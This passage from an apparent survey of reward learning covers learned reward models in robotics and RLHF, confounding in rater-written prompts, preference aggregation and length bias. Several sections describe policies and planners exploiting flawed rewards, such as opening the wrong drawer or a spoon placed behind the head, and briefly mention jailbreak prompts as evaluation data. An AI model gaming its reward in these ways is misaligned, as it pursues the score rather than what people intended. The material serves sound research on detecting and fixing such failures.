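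New comparisons can also leave gaps in the data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons during training, then froze the reward model and trained a fresh policy on it. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy longer between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the fresh policy worse. The comparisons had become concentrated on good behaviour, so the reward model probably guided a policy poorly while it was still moving at random. In a simpler task with two rooms, single networks sometimes gave very high rewards in the room the data hardly covered. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every fresh policy did at least as well as the original.

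The choice of what to compare matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it by comparing the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. In the feeding task, this would mean comparing a spoon behind the head with an ordinary attempt to feed the person, the kind of comparison that was missing. The method is designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the rater and, where it disagrees, to lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise that of the better one.

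In four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin treatment, this approach matched or beat every alternative tested. Learning a reward from scratch with repeated querying was less stable in three of the tasks, and extra comparisons sometimes made the policy worse. The answers to the comparisons were simulated, and each task began with a reward that was already partly right.

### Ranking trajectories to expose a spurious feature

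*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid worlds with spurious features. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water is correlated with success in the data, even though the agent could calm it by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow, but this changes in the test.

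The method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. A neural network that tracks uncertainty about its own weights picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking should be most informative, and a rater compares it with a few others until its place is clear. Placing a trajectory in a list of 30, the maximum allowed, takes about five answers if each one halves the remaining possibilities. The program then uses transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) to infer how the new trajectory compares with the rest.

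With the same number of questions, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a lava-crossing task and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room. All methods did poorly at finding a door. Each task had only five runs, and the improvement over random comparisons was significant at the 5% level in just one of the six tasks. In a separate test with 25 runs, the full method failed twice and random comparisons failed six times. Choosing pairs by information gain without the ranking also failed six times, so active selection alone did not reduce failures in this test.

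Random comparisons became as consistent as the new method only when the researchers used 1,500 of them. The new method used 150 ordinary comparisons and another 150 to build the ranking, so it needed one-fifth as many answers. The researchers describe the difference as tenfold because they count only the ordinary comparisons.

The method also depends on reliable answers, because one mistake can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. At the 20% error rate estimated earlier for people judging chatbot responses, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 33%. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and acknowledge this limitation.

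### Opening the wrong drawer

A spurious feature can do harm even when the behaviour is familiar. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the rate for the correct drawer by 10.2 percentage points and the rate for wrong drawers by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised them by 13.9 and 1.6 points.

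The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because the robot made little progress in most failures, which made them easy to tell apart from successes.

Training makes an outcome more common if its reward is higher than the average reward of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the correct drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 over all attempts, so both outcomes became more common. On a physical robot, training with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

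The spurious feature here is that any drawer opens. Luo and colleagues removed its influence by redrawing each scene with the other drawers back in their original positions and scoring the new images. In simulation, wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, and success rose by 14.1 points.

### Planners that search for high scores

A robot can exploit a faulty reward even if nobody trains a policy on that reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that use the reward to plan. At each step, the robot starts with a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, generates 256 random variations, and scores the next 20 steps of each. It then acts on an average of the plans, weighted towards those with the highest scores. The harder the search, the more weight the top-scoring plans get.

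The table shows the true return on a drawer-opening task.

| Reward used for planning | Gentle search | Hard search | Drawer opened with hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 500 simulated answers | 707 | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Learned from 300 human answers | 851 | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| True reward | – | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

The imitating policy scored 898 without search and opened the drawer every time. Searching stopped being harmful on this task with 2,000 simulated answers, and it helped on a window-opening task with every amount of data.

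One of the researchers supplied the 300 human answers without knowing the true returns. The answers matched the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the resulting reward model had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97. The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they did so only for the decided pairs. The order of near-ties matters because a planner chooses among similar plans.

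Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. If the planner averages over the best k of N plans, the difference between its estimated gain and its true gain is at most

σ × √(N/k − 1)

where σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 256 plans then has an estimated gain of about 2.8, but the possible error is 16σ, so a true gain is certain only if σ is below about 0.18. Averaging over the best half gives an estimated gain of 0.8 and a possible error of σ, so it can tolerate errors more than four times as large.

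Held-out accuracy does not reveal σ. The reward model trained on 500 simulated answers had an accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's own plans correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns. In one recorded run, it led the arm into a part of the workspace that the data did not cover, the same kind of gap as the spoon behind the head. When the model was trained on human answers, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

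In this study, asking again about the planner's own behaviour did help. When half of the 500 simulated answers were about that behaviour, hard search scored 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. With five reward models trained on these answers and a penalty where they disagreed, it scored 975 and opened the drawer in every run.

The researchers also tested a rule that limits the search according to how well the reward model ranks 100 pairs of the planner's plans. For the reward learned from human answers, ranking the pairs by true return made the rule stop the search altogether, and the drawer opened every time. When the person who had supplied the original answers ranked the plans, the rule limited the search too little, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, the drawer opened in all 10.

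## When the people who rate also write the prompts

In the robot experiments, a program decided which trajectories a rater would see, but chatbot users write their own prompts. The chatbot offers two responses to a prompt, and the developer records which one the user picks. Like the baker's customers who chose what to taste, users have knowledge and interests that influence both the prompts they write and the responses they like. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar use causal inference, familiar from drug trials, to work out when a reward model trained on such data can predict what people would choose.

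### The prompt as a treatment

A patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers observe only one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt x and two responses y and y′ as the treatment. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if the rater prefers y′. Each rater has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses, including those the rater will never see.

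To guide a policy, a reward model has to predict the average potential label, meaning how often raters in general would prefer y if they saw x. The data only show how often the raters who did see x preferred y. Three conditions make the two equal:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the rater's potential label for the prompt and responses that the rater actually saw.
- Unconfoundedness: raters' potential labels are independent of which prompt and responses they see.
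- Overlap: every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

The argument takes two steps:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the average over all raters. The first equality holds because unconfoundedness means that the raters who saw this combination would choose as raters in general would, and overlap means that some raters did see it. The second equality holds because, by consistency, those raters' potential labels are the labels in the data. The Bradley-Terry model then converts this probability into a difference in reward.

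When raters write their own prompts, the first equality can fail, because the people who ask a question may not be typical. If the developer knows what makes them different, such as their profession, the same argument works separately for each type of rater. Unconfoundedness then only has to hold within each type. Overlap becomes harder to satisfy, because raters of every type have to see every combination.

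### Experts and detailed answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like responses full of jargon. Suppose that half the raters are experts. They write technical prompts 90% of the time and prefer a detailed answer to a simple one 80% of the time. The other raters write technical prompts 10% of the time and prefer detail 30% of the time. If each group makes 500 comparisons between a detailed and a simple answer, the results are:

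| Raters | Detail wins, technical prompts | Detail wins, everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Others | 15 of 50 (30%) | 135 of 450 (30%) |
| All | 375 of 500 (75%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |

A reward model that is given the text but not the rater's identity will learn the bottom row. It will predict that people prefer detailed responses to technical prompts and simple responses to everyday ones, although neither group's taste depends on the prompt.

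To find out what would happen if prompts went to raters at random, the developer weights each group by its share of all raters instead of its share of the people who wrote technical prompts:

unadjusted: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

adjusted: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment, because it blocks the indirect path that links the prompt to the choice through the type of rater. The same calculation for everyday prompts also gives 55%, so the apparent effect of the topic disappears.

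The adjusted figure is less precise because half its weight comes from only 50 comparisons. Its standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the two groups had each judged 250 technical prompts. Matching that precision would take about three times as many comparisons. If only experts wrote technical prompts, the 30% in the table would be missing. The developer could substitute the other raters' figure for everyday prompts, but only by assuming that their taste is the same for both kinds of prompt.

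### When to leave the figure unadjusted

The 75% figure is right if the chatbot will serve the same people and they will keep writing their own prompts. Experts will then write nine in ten technical prompts, so the person asking will prefer a detailed answer 75% of the time, and adjusting the figure would make this forecast worse.

But the forecast depends on who uses the chatbot. If experts fell from half of the users to a quarter, they would write only three-quarters of the technical prompts, and detail would win 67.5% of the time. The 55% figure applies if everyone will receive the same technical material, as when a hospital sends it to staff and patients in equal numbers.

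Neither average describes a patient with a technical question, who has a 30% chance of preferring detail. A policy trained on either average would give that patient the detailed answer. If the chatbot can tell what type of person is asking, it should use the figures for that group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that developers need these group figures as well as the average.

### Overlap between features instead of texts

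Overlap can't literally hold for language, because there are endless possible prompts and responses and a typical dataset contains each one only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of latent features, which the developer doesn't observe directly. Some features belong to the prompt, such as its topic, some belong to the response, such as its length, and some depend on both, such as whether the response follows the instructions.

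If these features capture everything that affects the reward, overlap only has to hold for combinations of features. With one yes-or-no feature for the prompt and two for each response, there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations. The reward model can predict the choice between two new responses from the average choice in earlier comparisons with the same combination.

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's features drop out of the comparison if they add the same amount to both rewards. But people want a summary to be more concise than a story, so the value of a concise response depends on the task.

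Overlap can be relaxed in this way only if the list of features is complete. If the list omits a feature that affects the reward, the estimated effects of the other features are biased. Nobody has a complete list, so the reward model has to learn the features from the text, and it may learn spurious ones such as length or formatting instead.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following

Even when overlap holds, strongly correlated features require more comparisons, as in the earlier two-feature calculation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect with UltraFeedback, where each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one-quarter of the first score plus three-quarters of the second, and a program marked the response with the higher reward as preferred.

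The researchers made four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, with different correlations between the two features. The reward models received the text but not the scores. They then tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as in training, and on comparisons where the two features always favoured opposite responses.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
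|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points on the shifted test but by only 1.7 on the ordinary one. The gap between the columns is already 4.8 points with no correlation, so correlation does not explain all of it. When features have opposing effects, the two rewards tend to be closer together, which probably makes those comparisons harder. The third row is the most realistic, because the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

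If the feature differences were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the features would still disagree in about 14% of the comparisons, or about 2,150. One or two hundred such comparisons were enough in the earlier calculation, where the features were known, but here the reward model also had to learn them from the text.

This experiment has no confounder, since one fixed reward produced all the labels and both features affected that reward. The second experiment adds raters who want different things.

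### Raters with opposite objectives

HH-RLHF, the dataset used in several earlier experiments, has a helpful half and a harmless half. For the helpful half, people asked the chatbot for assistance and chose the more helpful response. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, and the dataset counts the other as preferred. The rater's objective therefore determined both the type of prompt and the standard of judgement. To break this link, Siththaranjan and two colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge comparisons from each half by the other half's objective.

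Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the original and new labels in different proportions. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. When all the prompts matched the rater's objective, there was no overlap. When half matched, the prompts were in effect random. The researchers told every reward model the rater's objective but not the type of prompt, and compared three designs:

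- The base model receives the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The two-headed model first turns the text into a list of 512 numbers without using the objective. It then passes the list to one of two small networks, or heads, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a third network that tries to guess the rater's objective from the 512 numbers.

In the adversarial model, the part that produces the numbers learns to minimise

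error in predicting choices − λ × error in guessing the objective

with λ set to 1, while the guesser learns to reduce its own error. The numbers should thus keep what helps to predict choices and lose what reveals the objective. In the training data, the objective is a stand-in for the type of prompt, so the aim is to stop the heads from relying on the type of prompt.

The table shows accuracy on mismatched prompts, such as a request for help with a crime judged for helpfulness.

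| Training prompts that match the objective | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no overlap) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% (random) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

Without overlap, all three models scored below 55%, and the adversarial model did worst. It scored 68.4% on matched prompts, so an ordinary held-out test would have made it look like the best of the three. No design can help without overlap, because the helpfulness head was never trained on helpfulness judgements for harmful prompts.

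When there was some overlap, the designs helped a good deal. The adversarial model trained on 6,000 mismatched comparisons (the 80% row) was more accurate than the base model trained on 15,000. The adversarial model was also slightly better than the two-headed model when prompts were random. Confounding can't explain that gain, because random prompts give the guesser no pattern to detect, so some of the benefit may come from a more general reduction in overfitting.

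Removing information about the prompt is also risky because the type of prompt can change what people want from a response, as the example of summaries and stories shows. An adversarial model that hides the type of prompt will lose such effects even when they are real.

The labels are also a problem, because people judged the matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 judged the mismatched ones. When both judged by the same objective, they agreed only 63% of the time. Adding mismatched comparisons therefore created overlap but also taught the models how GPT-3.5 judges, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The comparison between designs is more reliable, because all three learned from the same labels.

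The two-headed and adversarial models both need each rater's objective, which the developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from a user's history or demographics, or asking users to explain their choices.

### How closely prompts follow people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives some idea of how strong the link is in real conversations. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four of 21 language models. The researchers sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted a person's choice of topic. They found that 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants asked less about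 climate change than White participants did.

Preferences also differed within groups of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. Who the rater is therefore affects both the prompt and the preference, which makes it a confounder.

But participants' demographics are only weakly linked to the prompts they write. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. This is favorable for overlap between demographic groups, though the link to prompts may be much stronger for something like medical training.

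The dataset also shows how developers could record differences between raters in advance. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that before their first conversation, participants described their values, their experience with language models and the behaviour they wanted from AI. A description written afterwards could reflect the responses they had just read, so adjusting for it could introduce a new bias.

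### Differences that nobody recorded

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the reward model has no information about the raters. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model hidden context, such as the rater's income, instructions or mood. Hidden context affects the learned reward even when it is not a confounder. If every rater sees random prompts, the reward model still has to combine different people's choices into one score.

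They prove that if every pair of options is equally common, fitting the Bradley-Terry model combines the choices by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating an option drawn at random. Fitting adjusts each reward until the option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an option that wins more often overall gets a higher reward, whichever options it beats and however much its supporters care.

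One of their examples has three options:

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. B beats C in 90% of comparisons, which gives B the highest Borda count and therefore the highest reward. The fitted model gives A only a 46% chance of beating B.

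More comparisons would not help, because they don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose option D is worth 0 to everyone, and option E is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half. E beats D half the time and is worth 1 on average. If E were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, the comparison data would be identical, but E's average value would be −1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but harms the minority a lot. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also help, because it limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences.

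The Borda count also depends on which responses the raters see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two equally common types of rater. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. When the first two responses are equally common in the sample, DPO ranks the second above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sample, but the first above the second if the third makes up 4%. This example is close to a tie, but the paper also reports the same kind of reversal using survey answers from 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car.

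A policy can also learn to give a response that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

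Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. An approximate correction is possible if the developer knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. When every type of rater labels every comparison, the researchers can construct a version of DPO that converges on the right policy, but it can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. To use the rest, a developer has to train separate reward models.

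### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect these differences. Their reward model gives each response a range of scores, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation s, instead of a single score. In one version,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which Thurstone also used. A large s means that raters seem to disagree about the response. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context.

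On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The model detected the two standards in the combined data without being given the objectives. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers says the method is mainly useful for detection and advises developers to inspect the data wherever the spread is high.

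The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of the pairs. A version of the new model that scored each response near the bottom of that response's range preferred the harmful one in 13.4%. This version was less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

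This method can miss hidden context that is also a confounder. When the researchers first trained reward models on the original HH-RLHF labels, the models distinguished between the types of prompt, scoring responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness. The combined data then hardly looked like a mixture, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it.

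The same would happen with the experts if they wrote all the technical prompts and none of the everyday ones. Raters would choose the detailed answer in 80% of technical comparisons and 30% of everyday ones, as would a single group whose taste depended on the topic. As the link between raters and prompts tightens, there is less disagreement to detect.

### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

Where developers have recorded the confounder, they can try to adjust for it during training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, build the adjustment into DPO. Their target is

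P(y preferred to y′, if assigned) = Σ P(y preferred to y′ | x, u) × P(u)

where the sum runs over the values u of the confounder. This is the calculation that turned 75% into 55%. For HH-RLHF, u is the rater's objective. For SHP, a collection of Reddit posts in which users' votes decide the preferred reply, u is one of 18 discussion forums.

The researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points on SHP and 0.8 to 2.7 points on HH-RLHF. They also had a larger language model compare the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. Their method had the highest win rate in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, its win rate was the lowest (57.5%, against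 58.2% for ordinary DPO).

There are several reasons to doubt that removing confounding produced these gains. The formula depends on how raters with each objective judge each kind of prompt, but in HH-RLHF each kind of prompt comes with only one objective. This is the case without overlap, where all of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models failed.

The training algorithm also doesn't use the objective under which the rater made the choice. It adds values of u to the prompt at random, or adds each value in turn, and trains the model to predict the same choice whichever value it added. Applied to the experts, it would label the same technical comparisons "expert" and "non-expert" in equal numbers. The model would learn that raters choose the more detailed response 75% of the time under either label, and averaging the two would still give 75%.

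Finally, accuracy on held-out data from the same source is the wrong test, because a successful adjustment can lower it. In the example of the experts, an unadjusted reward model picks the detailed answer for technical prompts and the simple one for everyday prompts, and is right in 70% of held-out comparisons. A perfectly adjusted model picks the detailed answer for both and is right in only 55%. The reported accuracies are also all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of only 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points.

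Le and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded confounder would leave the adjustment incomplete. A better test of their method would use prompts assigned to raters at random.

### Assigning prompts at random

If a developer gives raters random prompts from a common pool, a rater's type no longer affects which prompts they see. The comparisons then give the 55% directly, even if nobody knows which raters are experts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised collection across a representative population the gold standard. Unlike backdoor adjustment, it works even for confounders nobody has thought of. But it doesn't remove hidden context, so the reward model will still combine the raters' preferences by Borda count unless the developer also records who the raters are.

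*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) trains a language model on people's reactions to individual texts that were randomly assigned to them. To estimate how people would react to the new model's writing, it weights each reaction by the probability that the new model produces the text divided by the probability that the experiment assigned it, so a text that is twice as likely under the new model counts double. This again requires overlap, because weighting cannot make up for kinds of text that the experiment never included.

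Randomisation has practical drawbacks. Many raters will have to judge answers to questions they would never ask, and someone without medical training may be unable to tell whether a technical medical answer is correct. The prompts in the pool also have to resemble those people will write in practice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a large study by Meta, shows that assigning prompts to raters is feasible. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each. The study then produced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that uses both set prompts and prompts that the raters wrote. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt. In that dataset, raters wrote every prompt after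 the first turn of a conversation, so only the opening prompts can be independent of the rater.

The same study found that random prompts are not enough if the responses are too similar. Across 21 language models, 60% to 80% of sets of four responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Raters who wanted such a response could not show that preference. When the researchers asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with a response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%.

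They then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained with ordinary responses beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained with the diverse responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same program chose the preferred responses and graded the results, so these figures show that the models could learn the program's preferences but don't show whether people would like the results.

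A developer can get much of the benefit of randomisation by randomising only some of the prompts. In the HH-RLHF experiment, raising the share of mismatched prompts from zero to 10% gave the adversarial model more than half of the improvement that full randomisation did. With two equally common types of rater, half of all randomly assigned prompts match their rater by chance, so assigning a fifth of the prompts at random would produce that 10%.

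The random fifth would be useful even without a record of the raters' types. In it, the more detailed answer would win 55% of technical comparisons, against 75% for prompts that raters wrote themselves. Comparing the two rates would reveal the confounding and, unlike a test for disagreement, would work best when prompts depend most on who is rating, because the gap would then be largest.

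## Length, formatting and flattery in language reward models

Assigning prompts to raters at random removes confounding by the rater's objective, but it leaves spurious features in the responses. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model trained on the choices of raters who like thoroughness may learn to reward length, regardless of who wrote the prompt. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studies the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) is a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, designed to stop policies from exploiting length.

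ODIN deals only with a feature that someone has named in advance. Two newer methods, CROME and CausalRM, are meant to remove spurious features that nobody has listed. CROME changes the training data, and CausalRM changes the reward model.

### How much length and wording matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, measured length bias with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. They selected the examples in which the correct response was shorter by at least a given number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). On these, they tested an ordinary reward model, their own method CROME, and RRM, a 2024 method that adds comparisons with responses borrowed from other prompts.

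| Correct response shorter by at least | Examples | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The ordinary model averaged 81% over the benchmark's four categories, so it did far worse when the better response was the shorter one.

Reward models can also be biased against longer responses. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compared the rewards that several models gave to correct solutions of maths problems and found that existing models tended to score longer solutions lower. A fixed length penalty would therefore help on some kinds of task and do harm on others.

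Wording also affects reward models' accuracy. The benchmark reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change which response is better, such as by paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or swapping the layouts of two maths answers. Its creators had not released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 kinds of alteration. On their version, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by about a fifth.

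### CROME's rewritten answers

CROME starts from an ordinary set of comparisons and adds new ones:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt with its two responses and lists five attributes that should determine how good a response is.
2. It rewrites the preferred response five times, making one attribute worse each time, and the rejected response five times, making one attribute better.
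3. A language model checks that each rewrite clearly changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. A program pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version.
5. The program also takes pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties.
6. An ordinary reward model predicts the label of every new pair. The program discards the pairs it already predicts well, meaning to within 0.2 when a tie counts as 0.5.

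A pair from step 4 is counterfactual because it shows how the same response would look with one attribute changed. The tied pairs are meant to differ only in things that should not matter. Neither answer in a tied pair addresses the new question, so any remaining preference must come from something like length or style.

One prompt in the data asks for two potential causes of global warming in tabular form. For this prompt, Gemini listed the attributes accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The table shows two of the resulting pairs and a tied pair made from another prompt.

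| Pair | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response and a less accurate copy | In the original, greenhouse gases trap heat. In the copy, they make the sky brighter. | Original better |
| Rejected response and a more accurate copy | The copy adds that the gases trap heat. | Copy better |
| Two answers about the themes of a 1621 play, attached to a question about computer cable standards | One lists the themes in more detail. | Tie |

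Starting from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, these steps produce 21 times as much data before the filter and 3.5 times as much after it.

### How the loss treats each pair

Original and rewritten comparisons use the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A tie counts as half an answer in each direction:

loss for a tie = − ½ [ log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap) ]

where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. (The paper prints this term with an extra minus sign that would widen the gap, but describes it as pulling the gap towards zero.)

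Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points above another. If the higher-scoring response is labeled better, training widens the gap, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12. If the pair is labeled a tie, training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size σ(2) − 0.5, or about 0.38, which reaches zero only when the rewards are equal.

### Why a clean rewrite is worth so much

The earlier example with two features shows what counterfactual pairs add. With 400 ordinary comparisons and a correlation of 0.99 between the features, each weight had a standard error of 0.71. Adding 400 pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second reduces the standard error to 0.10 for the first weight and 0.14 for the second, if raters judge the new pairs in the same way as the others. The new pairs give an estimate of the first weight, and subtracting it from the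 sum of the two weights, which the ordinary comparisons had already estimated well, gives the second. This works even when the correlation is exactly 1 and no number of ordinary comparisons could separate the two weights.

But each rewrite has to change only one feature. If every rewrite changed both features by one unit, the standard errors would stay at 0.71. The global-warming example suggests that changing only one is difficult. The better version is longer in eight of its ten rewritten pairs, because the rewrites add or remove correct explanations, which take up words. The two exceptions are the rewrites for conciseness, and one of those failed the check in step 3. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that changing one attribute can change others too, which is one reason they add the tied pairs.

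CROME always labels the improved version as better, so its labels lack the disagreements that determine the size of a difference in reward. A reward model can therefore learn from these pairs whether an attribute should raise or lower the reward, but little about how much accuracy should count against conciseness.

### CROME's results

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. The joint models take both responses as input and predict which is better, while the Bradley-Terry models score each response separately.

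| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Joint, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Joint, CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, CROME | 74.0% | 85.5% | 84.1% | 69.8% |

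CROME was the worst method by a small margin on held-out comparisons from its own training source, but the best on both outside benchmarks. Like adjusting for a confounder, a successful correction can lower accuracy on data from the training source.

But much of the gain comes from safety prompts. Among the Bradley-Terry models, CROME led RRM by 10.9 points on safety but trailed it by about 1 point on average over the other three categories. On reWordBench, the joint CROME model beat the joint RRM model on 21 of the 23 alterations, but about 60% of its total lead comes from three alterations that put jailbreak instructions in front of a harmful request. Safety may also explain part of CROME's success on the length test, because a correct refusal is often short. On the alteration that pastes the losing code after the winning code, CROME was 31 points less accurate than RRM.

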